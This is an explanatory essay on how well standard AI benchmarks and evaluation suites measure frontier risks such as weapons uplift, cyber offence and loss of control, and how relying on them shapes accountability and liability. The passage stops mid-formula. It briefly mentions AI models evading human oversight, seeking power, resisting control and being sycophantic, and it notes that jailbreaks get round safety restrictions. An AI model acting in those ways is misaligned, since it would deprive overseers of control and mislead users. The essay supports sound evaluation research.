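# How well standard AI evaluations measure frontier risks, and how relying on them affects accountability

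## What the standard tests are and who answers for the results

An AI model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, code, images or actions. Before releasing a new model, a company usually runs it through a series of tests and publishes the scores. Customers use the scores to choose between products, journalists use them to say which company leads, and governments consider them when judging how concerned to be about a new model. Many of the tests are public and used across the industry, so readers can compare models from different companies.

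The most capable AI models, known as frontier models, might make large-scale harm possible, chiefly through biological or chemical weapons, cyberattack, manipulation of people, or loss of human control over the models themselves. Harm of this kind is a frontier risk, and anything a model can do that would materially help to cause it is a dangerous capability. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that companies and governments base highly consequential decisions about releasing models partly on evaluations.

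### Benchmarks, suites and the software that runs them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A simple example is MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including practice questions for exams such as the US medical licensing test. The tester shows the model a question with four possible answers, sometimes after up to five solved examples from the same subject. The letter the model rates most probable counts as its answer, and the score is the share of questions it gets right. Guessing yields 25%, and the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored 43.9%. The researchers estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, though they had to make educated guesses for exams that lacked statistics.

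"Evaluation" covers benchmarks as well as open-ended attempts by specialists to make a model misbehave, trials with human volunteers, and reviews of a company's safety procedures.

A standard evaluation suite is a set of widely used benchmarks that many developers run and report in much the same way. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced one of the best known, HELM, which aims to test every model on the same scenarios as far as possible. The full suite has 42 scenarios. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) used a lighter version, HELM-lite, because it takes less computing. HELM-lite has ten parts, including MMLU and tests of medical and legal knowledge, story comprehension, translation and mathematics.

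The software that runs tests is a separate thing, and it is easy to mistake for a test. A good example is the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, a free package from the British government body that examines advanced models. An evaluation in Inspect has three parts:

- The dataset is a table of prompts, each with a correct answer or some guidance for grading.
- The solver determines what happens to each prompt. The simplest solver passes it to the model and collects the reply. More elaborate ones have the model criticise its own draft, or work with tools over many turns.
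- The scorer marks the result, by comparing text or by having another model grade it.

The user picks all three. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Inspect also comes with over 200 ready-made evaluations, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes it as a flexible framework for fields as different as coding, reasoning and general knowledge. Because Inspect is so flexible, a reader who learns that a company used it still has to find out what the company tested. The introductory example in Inspect's documentation is a psychology puzzle about whether one person can work out what another wrongly believes, and the same program could just as easily run a test about nerve agents.

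The harness is the software, tools and budget that testers give a model for a test. Elicitation is the testers' effort to get the model's best performance, for instance by trying better prompts or giving it extra training. Changing either can change the same model's score on the same questions.

### Three groups of tests

Some tests measure general ability, including MMLU and its intended successor, Humanity's Last Exam. By early 2025, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). The test is therefore saturated, meaning that leading models score too high to be told apart by their results. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions written by subject experts. Its organisers rejected any question that the leading models of the time could already answer.

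Another group of tests covers everyday safety, meaning how a model treats ordinary users and requests. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is a handwritten benchmark that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes. One item introduces a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks who was forgetful. Unless the story includes that information, the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The benchmark has 58,492 such examples across nine social dimensions. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions written to elicit common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), developed for the industry consortium MLCommons, gives a chatbot prompts in 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to defamation, and grades how well it resists them on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent.

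The tests in the last group are the most closely related to frontier risk. Testers cannot ethically let someone try to release a pathogen with a model's help, so they use a proxy, a measurable task that stands in for the danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an association of leading developers, lists several proxies in common use. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) consists of questions on biological, chemical and computer security whose answers might interest an attacker. LAB-Bench consists of practical tasks from biological research, and the Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting virology experiments. For cyberattack, testers put a model into a mock computer network and record how far it gets in breaking through.

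The quality of a proxy depends on its construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A model might know every fact on a virology exam and still be no use to an amateur working in a lab, or it might fail the exam and still give that amateur the one hint they were missing. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers often do too little to check the validity of benchmarks.

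AILuminate has a category for indiscriminate weapons, but it grades how a system responds to hazardous requests, not whether the system has dangerous capabilities. A model can earn an excellent grade by refusing these requests and still have the knowledge to fulfil them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping less restricted versions of a model for capability tests, because safety training masks abilities that even a poorly equipped attacker could reach with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the restrictions.

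### From a score to a decision

A large AI company has probably published a safety framework, a policy that sets out thresholds, tests and safeguards for severe risks. Its capability thresholds are levels of dangerous capability at which the company has said it will add safeguards or hold the model back. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy a biological weapon.

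The company then needs evidence about which side of the threshold the model is on. The Frontier Model Forum sets out a rough order for gathering it, starting with a comparison that takes little effort. The company runs the new model on biology benchmarks and general ones such as MMLU, then compares the scores with those of an older model it has already judged safe enough. It may not need deeper testing if the new model does consistently worse, or if it does modestly better but still seems far from the threshold. Closer to the threshold, scores are a less reliable guide to danger, since a small gain on a benchmark could reflect meaningful progress towards the threshold.

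In that case the company looks for bottlenecks, which are skills that a would-be attacker lacks and cannot easily get. Laboratory technique is the usual example. If the model performs well below human experts on the relevant tasks, the company can argue that the bottleneck remains. If no bottleneck seems to remain, the company can have novices simulate a large part of the attack, some with the model and some without it. The difference between the two groups' results is the uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. A test like this, designed for one stated path to harm, is a purpose-built evaluation. It takes far more time and expert labour than running MMLU.

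People eventually have to judge what the test results mean. The Frontier Model Forum says that one of the hardest parts of the work is deciding what level of performance would really lower the barriers to an attack. Some frameworks tie this judgement to benchmark scores. Bengio and colleagues include two examples in a table of published frameworks. xAI bases its thresholds on public benchmark scores, and Magic, a smaller developer, tests for dangerous capabilities once a model's benchmark score is high enough. Under policies like these, the choice of benchmark largely determines when a developer has to act.

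Frameworks also differ in what they require when a model reaches a threshold. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues tabulated, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards and security controls for a model at its "High" level. At "Critical", it requires OpenAI to halt further development until the safeguards and controls meet a stricter standard. Meta's framework prohibits release at "High". Companies can act without proof of danger. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

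The public learns the results mainly from the model report, often called a system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe how it was tested and how it performed. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), these documents can give little detail about how the company arrived at its results.

### Why organisations choose standard tests

First, benchmarks are cheaper to run than trials with volunteers. A program can run and mark a benchmark without a specialist present, whereas a trial may need weeks and a laboratory. Models can now mark even free-form answers. Lin and colleagues trained a model to judge whether answers to their questions were true, and it agreed with human judges 90 to 96% of the time on answers from models it had not seen before. AILuminate also uses models as graders, with people checking a small share of the responses.

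Standard tests also let people compare results, which they can't do when two companies each write their own biology exam. The Frontier Model Forum warns that even companies using the same benchmark may run and score it inconsistently, which is a reason to agree on the procedure as well as the questions. Ghosh and colleagues make this argument for AILuminate. A common protocol keeps the quality of testing steady from one assessment to the next and lets others repeat the test, including an outside assessor, meaning a person or body independent of the developer that tests its models or examines its practices.

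A less obvious benefit of an agreed list of tests, and perhaps the best argument for one, is that it makes selective reporting easier to spot. A company that designs its own tests can set questions it knows its model will pass, or quietly drop the ones that went badly. With an agreed list, a missing result is conspicuous. Some benchmarks also keep part of their material secret, such as AILuminate's hidden prompts and a private set of questions for Humanity's Last Exam, so that a developer cannot simply train its model on the answers.

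These advantages may be enough for someone choosing a chatbot for a bank's help desk. But any fixed test is inexpensive and repeatable, even one that measures the wrong thing. Ghosh and colleagues caution that no evaluation can guarantee safety, and that readers should treat AILuminate's results only as measurements within specific categories of hazard and kinds of use.

### Accountability, blame and liability

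Accountability is an organisation's duty to explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Describing it in a particular case requires saying who answers to whom, for what, and with what consequence. In a hypothetical case, a developer runs the usual suite of tests, gets good scores and releases its model. Six months later, an attacker uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers.

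If an attacker misuses a model, the developer is the obvious party to hold responsible, but another firm may have built the product that the attacker used, and a third may have hosted it. Before release, the developer may well answer to nobody. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision, at that stage, about how much risk to accept. Outside assessors may not fill this gap. NPR reported in September 2026 that they work without uniform rules and that the developers hold most of the bargaining power. Whoever is held responsible could face a fine, an order to withdraw the model, lost customers, or no penalty at all.

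The choice of tests matters most in deciding what the developer must answer for. The developer might have to answer for the damage to the hospital. It might have to answer only for its procedure, in which case "we ran the tests that everyone runs" is almost a complete reply. Or it might have to explain why it thought those tests were enough.

Blame, unlike accountability, is a judgement that somebody did wrong, and anyone can make it, with or without the power to demand an explanation. The public may blame a company that does not have to answer to any authority, and a company may have to explain a release to a regulator even when it went well.

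Legal liability is narrower than accountability. It is a legally enforceable obligation to pay compensation or bear a penalty. A person who sues for compensation usually has to show a harm and connect it to the defendant's conduct, which is difficult with AI. Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain whether existing liability rules are adequate, because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users. Companies also keep much of the relevant information to themselves.

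Courts and the public often judge whether an organisation took reasonable care by comparing its conduct with customary practice, which is what most organisations in its field do. Standard tests affect both blame and liability by becoming part of that practice, and shared benchmarks are well placed to do so. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that organisations use AILuminate to learn the industry's current standards and to align their priorities with those of market leaders. This is sensible advice for a firm that wants to improve its chatbot, but following it also helps make the test customary. A firm that has followed custom then has a defence, whether or not the test was any good at finding the danger.

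Do the tests that most developers run detect the capabilities that could cause large-scale harm? When the tests miss one, does having run them change who is accountable for it?

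## What the test questions cover

A test can't detect an ability that none of its questions require, so reading the questions is a fairly reliable way to find subjects the test misses. It shows much less about how well the test measures the subjects it covers. A model that passes a virology exam may still be no help in a laboratory, and to find out, researchers have to compare scores with evidence from outside the test.

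### Sorting 194,955 questions

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) sorts the questions in six benchmarks by what they test, using categories from the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI law. The code lists 13 capabilities, or things a model can do, such as finding and exploiting a security hole, and nine propensities, or ways a model tends to behave, such as discriminating against a group of people.

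To choose the benchmarks, the researchers searched the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and found 23 in use. MMLU was the only one that all five companies reported. Two companies reported BBQ, which tests for stereotypes, and two reported TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The researchers selected these three, plus CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier models did badly. They added Humanity's Last Exam, which none of the company documents mentioned, to see whether a newer test would do better.

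They had a model do most of the labelling. First, experts in AI safety, ethics and regulation labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. Three models then labelled the same sample, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the experts. The researchers measured closeness with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement. If two labellers agree on a share *p* of the items, and would agree on a share *c* by chance, then

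kappa = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

A kappa of 0 means the labellers agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. Gemini scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, which is good by the usual standards. It then labelled the whole collection. These are the main counts that Prandi and colleagues report:

| What the question tests | Number of questions |
|---|---|
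| Hallucination (stating false things as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Handling images, sound and other media | 9,502 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capability | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capability | 17 |
| Power-seeking or resistance to control | 15 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
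| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Another table in the paper has slightly different totals for the first three rows (106,680 for hallucination, for instance), but the pattern is the same.

Even the large question counts overstate coverage. MMLU accounts for 88,648 of the hallucination questions, and most of these are ordinary exam questions. They count as hallucination questions because a model that answers one wrongly has stated something false. TruthfulQA, which was written to elicit falsehoods, contributes only 738. Most of the questions under "images, sound and other media" also come from MMLU and contain no images or sound. A typical one describes a geometrical diagram in words.

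The paper also reports that, in the average benchmark, 61.6% of questions test for hallucination, 31.2% for unreliable performance and 17.2% for bias. The figures for all the categories add up to about 136% because one question can carry several labels. Of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1,852 are labelled for hallucination, 1,855 for unreliable performance and 1,852 for the tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways. The averages also give each benchmark equal weight, regardless of its length or how lopsided its content is. Hallucination accounts for 93% of TruthfulQA and 7% of BBQ.

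### How far to trust the counts

Prandi and colleagues take the 1,852 "harmful use" labels to mean that harmful use is a high priority in Humanity's Last Exam. This is hard to believe, because it's not clear how getting one of its expert questions right or wrong would reveal a wish to do harm. The three nearly equal counts suggest instead that Gemini gave most of the exam's questions the same set of labels.

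The check against human experts might not have caught this sort of mistake, and it is weakest for the categories that matter most to frontier risk. A sample of 597 from nearly 195,000 questions would probably include none of the 17 on weapons or the 31 on cyberattack. The good kappa scores therefore come almost entirely from common labels like hallucination and bias, and are little evidence of how accurately Gemini applies rare ones.

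Prandi and colleagues argue that the counts of zero would hold even with a fair amount of labelling error. They are surely right about evading oversight, since it's difficult to imagine a multiple-choice question that tests whether a model can hide its actions from the people monitoring it. The count of 17 is more open to dispute, because MMLU has whole subjects on virology and computer security, and a more generous reader could have counted many of those questions as relevant to weapons or cyberattacks.

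The collection includes 115,700 questions from MMLU, about seven times the 15,908 in the exam itself. This is probably because the usual download of MMLU includes about 100,000 practice questions from other datasets, which don't count towards the scores that developers publish. If so, the percentages don't accurately reflect what developers test. But the small question counts would still be small, because removing practice questions could only reduce them.

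The researchers' exclusions are a more serious limit. They left out benchmarks of pure coding and mathematics because they considered them to have little direct bearing on safety. Yet their own list of benchmarks in use includes SWE-bench, which has models fix faults in real software, a skill that plausibly matters for both cyberattacks and automated AI research. They also left out the tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, although they list both OpenAI and Anthropic as users. Without these specialist biology tests, the collection was bound to contain very few questions on biological weapons.

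Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies commission specialised evaluations, but say that these are often confidential and aren't part of the standard public evidence. That is a fair reply about confidential tests, since regulators and journalists can't weigh unpublished results. It is weaker for SecureBio's tests, which the researchers found by reading the companies' public documents.

There is also no general shortage of public tests on these subjects. By September 2026, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues had assembled 19 public benchmarks that together touch on all four of the EU code's risk categories, though they acknowledge that the coverage is uneven (*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, 2026).

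The zeros apply only to general-purpose benchmarks, not to everything developers do. Still, a developer that ran only those benchmarks would have almost no direct evidence about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, however many questions its model had answered.

### Covering a topic and measuring a risk

The EU code names four large risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Prandi and colleagues matched their labels to these risks and calculated what share of the collection relates to each. Harmful manipulation accounted for 88.2%, and each of the others for less than 2%.

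A company could quote the 88.2% to a regulator, accurately, as a sign that the usual tests have manipulation well in hand. They don't. The researchers reached the figure by adding up five labels:

104,640 (hallucination) + 56,249 (bias) + 9,502 (media) + 813 (misalignment) + 642 (manipulation) = 171,846

Dividing the sum by 194,955 gives 88.1%, which the paper reports as 88.2%. Only the last 642 labels, or 0.3% of the collection, are for manipulation itself. The sum also counts a question twice if it has two of the labels, so a "coverage" figure calculated this way could exceed 100%.

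The other labels are somewhat relevant, since propaganda often contains false claims and stereotypes. But getting facts wrong on a test is different from persuading people. A model that never made a factual mistake might be an especially good manipulator, even though it would score very well on the hallucination questions.

The same padding inflates the smaller figures. Of the 3,396 labels that count towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, 17 concern the capability itself. More than half of the rest are the doubtful "harmful use" labels from Humanity's Last Exam. Loss of control has 844 labels, of which 813 are for misalignment. Most of those 813 belong to MMLU questions about ethical theories from philosophy exams, which a model can answer correctly without acting on the theories.

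A benchmark covers a topic if it has questions about it, but it measures a risk only if its score would change noticeably when the risk changed. MMLU contains 16 of the 17 questions on weapons capability. If all 16 are in its test set, and a new model answers them all correctly where the previous model got them all wrong, those answers would raise the overall MMLU score by about a tenth of a percentage point, too little for readers of that score to notice.

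Reporting those questions separately wouldn't help much. On a test of 17 questions, a model that scored 50% would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points in either direction. More questions would shrink the margin, but they would still measure only what the model knows.

A test with no questions on weapons might still give some warning if it exercises skills that a weapon-maker needs. Similarly, SWE-bench could provide evidence about hacking ability even if none of its questions mention hacking. So even an accurate count of a test's topics can't establish whether its scores predict harm.

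### Tests designed with safety in mind

General exams such as MMLU are easy to criticize for missing dangerous capabilities, since they weren't written to find them. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks that were designed with safety in mind. They searched papers from the main machine-learning conferences and a preprint library for words such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" and "red teaming". They then read the benchmarks in batches until they stopped finding new patterns, after about 160, and continued to 210 to be sure.

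Yu and colleagues define safety broadly, as any effort to reduce harm from AI, so a test of gender stereotypes counts as much as a test of weapons knowledge. Their percentages therefore describe safety benchmarks in general, and frontier risk is only one part of what those benchmarks cover. They describe the exact counts as indicative because sorting the benchmarks took a good deal of judgement.

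The first question was whether each benchmark could turn up anything unexpected. In 170 of the 210 (81%), the designers had fixed the risk and the prompts in advance. A typical example is a list of known jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new versions of a known risk, for example with a program that keeps altering an attack until one gets through. Five take a problem that engineers already know from elsewhere, such as worse performance in unfamiliar conditions, and treat it as a safety matter. Only two were set up to find behaviour nobody had thought of. In one of these, LLMArena, researchers put several models together and observe what happens.

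For some frontier risks, the 81% isn't much of a criticism. Nerve agents are a known danger, and anyone testing whether a model can help make one should use questions chosen in advance. Fixed questions also let people compare models. The criticism is stronger for loss of control, because researchers can't list all the ways a model might escape supervision, and a fixed set of prompts will contain only the ones they've thought of.

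Yu and colleagues found that 143 of the benchmarks, or 68%, rely on single exchanges, in which the tester sends one message and the model replies. This figure is less prominent in the review but probably more troubling, because breaking into a network or earning a person's trust in order to manipulate them takes many steps, with setbacks along the way. A test that ends after one reply can cover either subject without giving the model a chance to attempt it.

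In 166 of the benchmarks in the review (79%), the main or only result is a pass-or-fail rate. A model that complies with one harmful request in a hundred therefore has a failure rate of 1%, whether it writes a crude insult or working instructions for a nerve agent.

Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the grades, such as earlier research, an industry standard or a published usage policy. The other 22 rely on the designers' own judgement or on grades generated by a model, or they give no reason. It's also often unclear how much worse one grade is than another. An average is meaningful if a reply with a severity of 4 is twice as bad as one with a severity of 2, but it greatly understates the harm of the most severe replies if a 4 is a thousand times as bad.

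### From refusal rates to exposure

One proposal in the review is to combine test results with information about what people actually ask for. A typical safety benchmark reports a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Yu and colleagues multiply the share it doesn't decline by the prevalence of that kind of request, meaning how often it comes up in real use:

exposure per request = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

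They took refusal rates from AIR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model ought to turn down, and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges between people and chatbots. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, refused 80.6% of the benchmark's requests for sexual content and 84.8% of those involving violence or extremism. On the benchmark, then, the two categories look about equally well guarded. In WildChat, however, sexual content makes up 5.93% of requests, and violence or extremism 0.79%. The formula gives:

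- sexual content: (1 − 0.806) × 0.0593 ≈ 0.0115, or 11.5 per thousand requests
- violence or extremism: (1 − 0.848) × 0.0079 ≈ 0.0012, or 1.2 per thousand requests

The exposures differ by a factor of nearly ten. (These figures are from the paper's appendix. A short table in the main text swaps the two categories' refusal rates and results, so a reader who multiplies the numbers printed there gets 9.0 and 1.5 per thousand, which match neither of the printed results.)

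The corrected figure is more useful than a bare refusal rate, at least for someone running a chatbot who wants to know which problem users will meet more often. But it estimates only exposure, as the expected number of unrefused requests, and doesn't measure what happens afterward. Most adults who receive an explicit story from a chatbot are probably unharmed, while one useful reply to a violent extremist could lead to deaths. Yu and colleagues make the same point about severity, and add that doubling the failures on extremist requests might do much more than double the harm.

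The estimate also has weak inputs. WildChat's users are not a random sample of the public. The formula treats AIR-Bench's requests as typical of what people ask for in each category, though test designers may well write harder or stranger requests than ordinary users do.

To get from exposure to harm, Yu and colleagues add further terms. Their worked example is the yearly copyright bill for a service with 1,000 daily users who each send ten requests, or about 3.65 million requests a year. It goes like this:

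1. About 1% of requests in WildChat follow a known jailbreak pattern. Nobody knows what share of these concern copyright, so the calculation uses the whole 1%.
2. In tests with jailbreaks, GPT-4 Turbo gave in to 0.6% of requests for copyrighted material.
3. About 0.2% of infringements lead to a penalty. This comes from comparing roughly 4,000 new US copyright lawsuits a year with about two million takedown notices.
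4. A typical award in 202 US cases was $31,591.

Multiplying everything together gives about $14,000, which the researchers round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000. They present the result as an illustration of the method, and it would be a poor basis for a budget.

The $31,591 figure is the middle of the awards on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase covers the same distance. Calculating an expected loss requires the ordinary average, which a few enormous awards pull up. The researchers put the upper end of the usual range at about $2.9 million. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve, the ordinary average is about thirteen times $31,591, and the expected bill rises in proportion. Even in an ordinary area like copyright, rare, very large losses can account for most of the expected loss.

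Another example in the paper shows that the final estimate may depend little on the model. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave below-standard replies 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times greater for the OpenAI model, mainly because the researchers put its platform's share of teenage users at 59%, against 3% for Claude. Such an estimate could help a health agency decide which company to call first, but it doesn't show that one model is more dangerous to the teenager using it.

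The prevalence formula is close to useless on its own for frontier risks. If one request in ten million sought help with a biological weapon, and a model refused none of them, its exposure would be 0.0000001 per request. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of Claude 3 Haiku's figure for sexual content, so a developer who ranked problems this way would put biological weapons last. Adding severity would move them up the list, but the developer would then need to know how likely the model's help is to lead to an attack, and how many people the attack would kill. No dataset like WildChat exists for bioterrorists, and there is no set of 202 past cases to average. A refusal rate can't supply the missing numbers either, because it measures whether the model agreed to help, not whether the help was any good.

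## What the scores track

To find out whether a score tracks a danger, researchers can examine how well the test's designers connected the test to what they meant to measure. They can also compare many models on many tests to see which scores correlate.

### How designers justify their tests

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed an existing one. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A model screened out off-topic papers, and 29 experts went through the remaining 522 by hand.

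For each benchmark, the experts recorded the phenomenon its designers wanted to measure, the task, the scoring rule, and the claims the designers made from the results. In GSM8K, a popular mathematics test, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving school word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer. Bean and colleagues think GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics. They are more cautious about using it as evidence of logical reasoning, because a model also needs reading comprehension and arithmetic to do well.

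Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. This was often true of tests of whether models behave as people want, because researchers disagree about what words like "harmlessness" mean. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or ran statistical tests, so readers usually can't tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and even a designer's suggestion that the test better captured what users want could count as evidence.

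These percentages are approximate. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review and those published in specialist venues. The omitted benchmarks may include some of the tests most relevant to frontier risk.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into an eight-part checklist for designers:

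1. Define the phenomenon precisely, and measure its components separately.
2. Measure nothing else. A model shouldn't fail a chemistry question because it laid out the answer wrongly.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole range of the task.
4. Explain where any reused questions came from and what their limits are.
5. Check whether models have seen the questions in training, and keep some questions back.
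6. Report the sample size and the uncertainty in the scores.
7. Study the mistakes that models make.
8. Argue for the test's validity, with reference to real uses and to similar tests.

Their example for the third item is a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use convenient numbers, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will handle awkward ones. The seventh item is probably the most neglected in discussions of frontier risk. If a model fails a virology question by refusing to answer, the failure doesn't measure its knowledge of virology.

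### Safety scores that rise with capability

A designer can follow most of the checklist and still measure general ability under another name. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in safety benchmarks. They use the title word to mean presenting an improvement in general ability as an improvement in safety.

The researchers first needed a single number for each model's general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores that varied most across the models, and used that sum as the capability score. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation between the chat models.

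Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, 0% means the rankings are unrelated, and −100% means the order is reversed. They arranged the safety scores so that higher always meant safer. For comparison, the ordinary tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

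| Benchmark | What it is supposed to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, when the story settles the answer | Avoiding stereotypes | 76.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| BBQ, when the story leaves the answer open | Avoiding stereotypes | −37.3% |
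| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

A developer could train a larger model, do no safety work, and expect better scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise bad conduct, which a capable model can do without behaving better. On the sycophancy test, which measures behaviour, the more capable models did worse.

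The two BBQ rows show how much the choice of questions matters. Some BBQ stories state who was forgetful, so the model only has to read carefully, and its score follows general ability. Others leave this open, and the model has to answer without relying on a stereotype. The benchmark's designers included the first kind as a point of comparison, but Ren and colleagues found Google DeepMind presenting results on it as a safety measure.

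An improvement can still be useful when the correlation is high. People who use a model with a better TruthfulQA score probably do get fewer falsehoods. The objection is to counting this as safety progress that the developer made separately. A low correlation doesn't show that a test is good, since random scores would have a correlation of about zero.

The models in the study are now old, and they ranged from one with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to some more than a hundred times larger. Over such a wide range, almost any test that requires a model to understand the question will rank the models in a similar order. Among the few leading models a regulator might compare today, the correlations could be much weaker.

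### One capability, or several?

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the "capabilities" researchers extract from tables of scores often stand in for model size. Ren and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they compared safety scores with the amount of computing used in training, the correlations were nearly the same as with capability: 81.6% for ETHICS, 83.1% for TruthfulQA and 79.8% for MT-Bench.

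Kearns proposes a statistical model in which an AI model's size helps predict its abilities, and its abilities help predict its scores, with some measurement error. When he fitted it to results from a public leaderboard, the dominant factor that seemed to represent size disappeared. The remaining abilities also predicted scores on unseen tests better than a rival method did. The warning about safetywashing still holds, because a score that rises with size does so without any safety work. But his result is a reason to doubt that a single capability index can show how a model compares on every skill, including the dangerous ones. His data came from reasoning tasks, so he didn't test this for weapons or hacking.

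Safety benchmarks also measure more than one property. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Among the 134 models with complete results, one underlying factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' estimated abilities, and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but acknowledge that it isn't clear from the data whether there are two factors or three.

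HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward a model for refusing harmful requests, and models that did well on one usually did well on the other (a correlation of 0.89). OR-Bench-Hard rewards a model for answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its scores correlated negatively with both. A developer who averages the eight scores therefore counts strictness several times, and can raise the average by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

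*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the American research institute Ai2, suggests that some safety tests measure something other than ability. It analysed the results of 100 models on 16 benchmarks, without using information about what each benchmark was for, and found two main dimensions, which the researchers identified as general reasoning and safety. Six tests of jailbreaks and harmful requests correlated strongly with safety, with absolute values between 0.84 and 0.91. (Ai2 reports these correlations as negative, presumably because the dimension's direction is arbitrary.) The bias benchmark BBQ, taken as a whole, had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and almost none with safety.

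### Why a danger score should rise with capability

The objection to safetywashing doesn't apply to tests of dangerous capability. Troubleshooting a virology experiment is a capability, and it draws on the same reading, memory and reasoning as an ordinary exam. If scores on a virology test were unrelated to general ability, the first thing to check would be whether the answer key had errors.

WMDP, the set of questions on biological, chemical and computer security, can be scored as a test of safety or of ability. Ai2 scored it as a safety test, on which a model does well by refusing or failing to give the dangerous answer. These scores had a correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning, which means that models with better reasoning usually revealed more dangerous knowledge. A developer who reported rising accuracy on WMDP only as a gain in ability would omit the gain in hazardous knowledge,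 which is the part that matters for frontier risk.

The square of the 0.89 correlation is about 0.79, so nearly four-fifths of the variation in WMDP scores goes along with general reasoning. For these 100 models, a general reasoning score would have predicted the WMDP score fairly well, even though the reasoning tests contain hardly any questions about weapons.

A model's general score would be least reliable as a guide when testers most needed it. A developer might train a model on specialist biology papers or remove them from the training data. Either choice could change what the model knows about pathogens while barely affecting its general score. Ai2's models also all date from March 2025 or earlier.

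### How much a tester learns from one question

Both Ai2 and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used item response theory, a method from the study of human exams. An ordinary percentage treats every question (or item) alike. Item response theory gives each question its own difficulty, and estimates how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. In the common two-parameter version, the probability that a model answers correctly is

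P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

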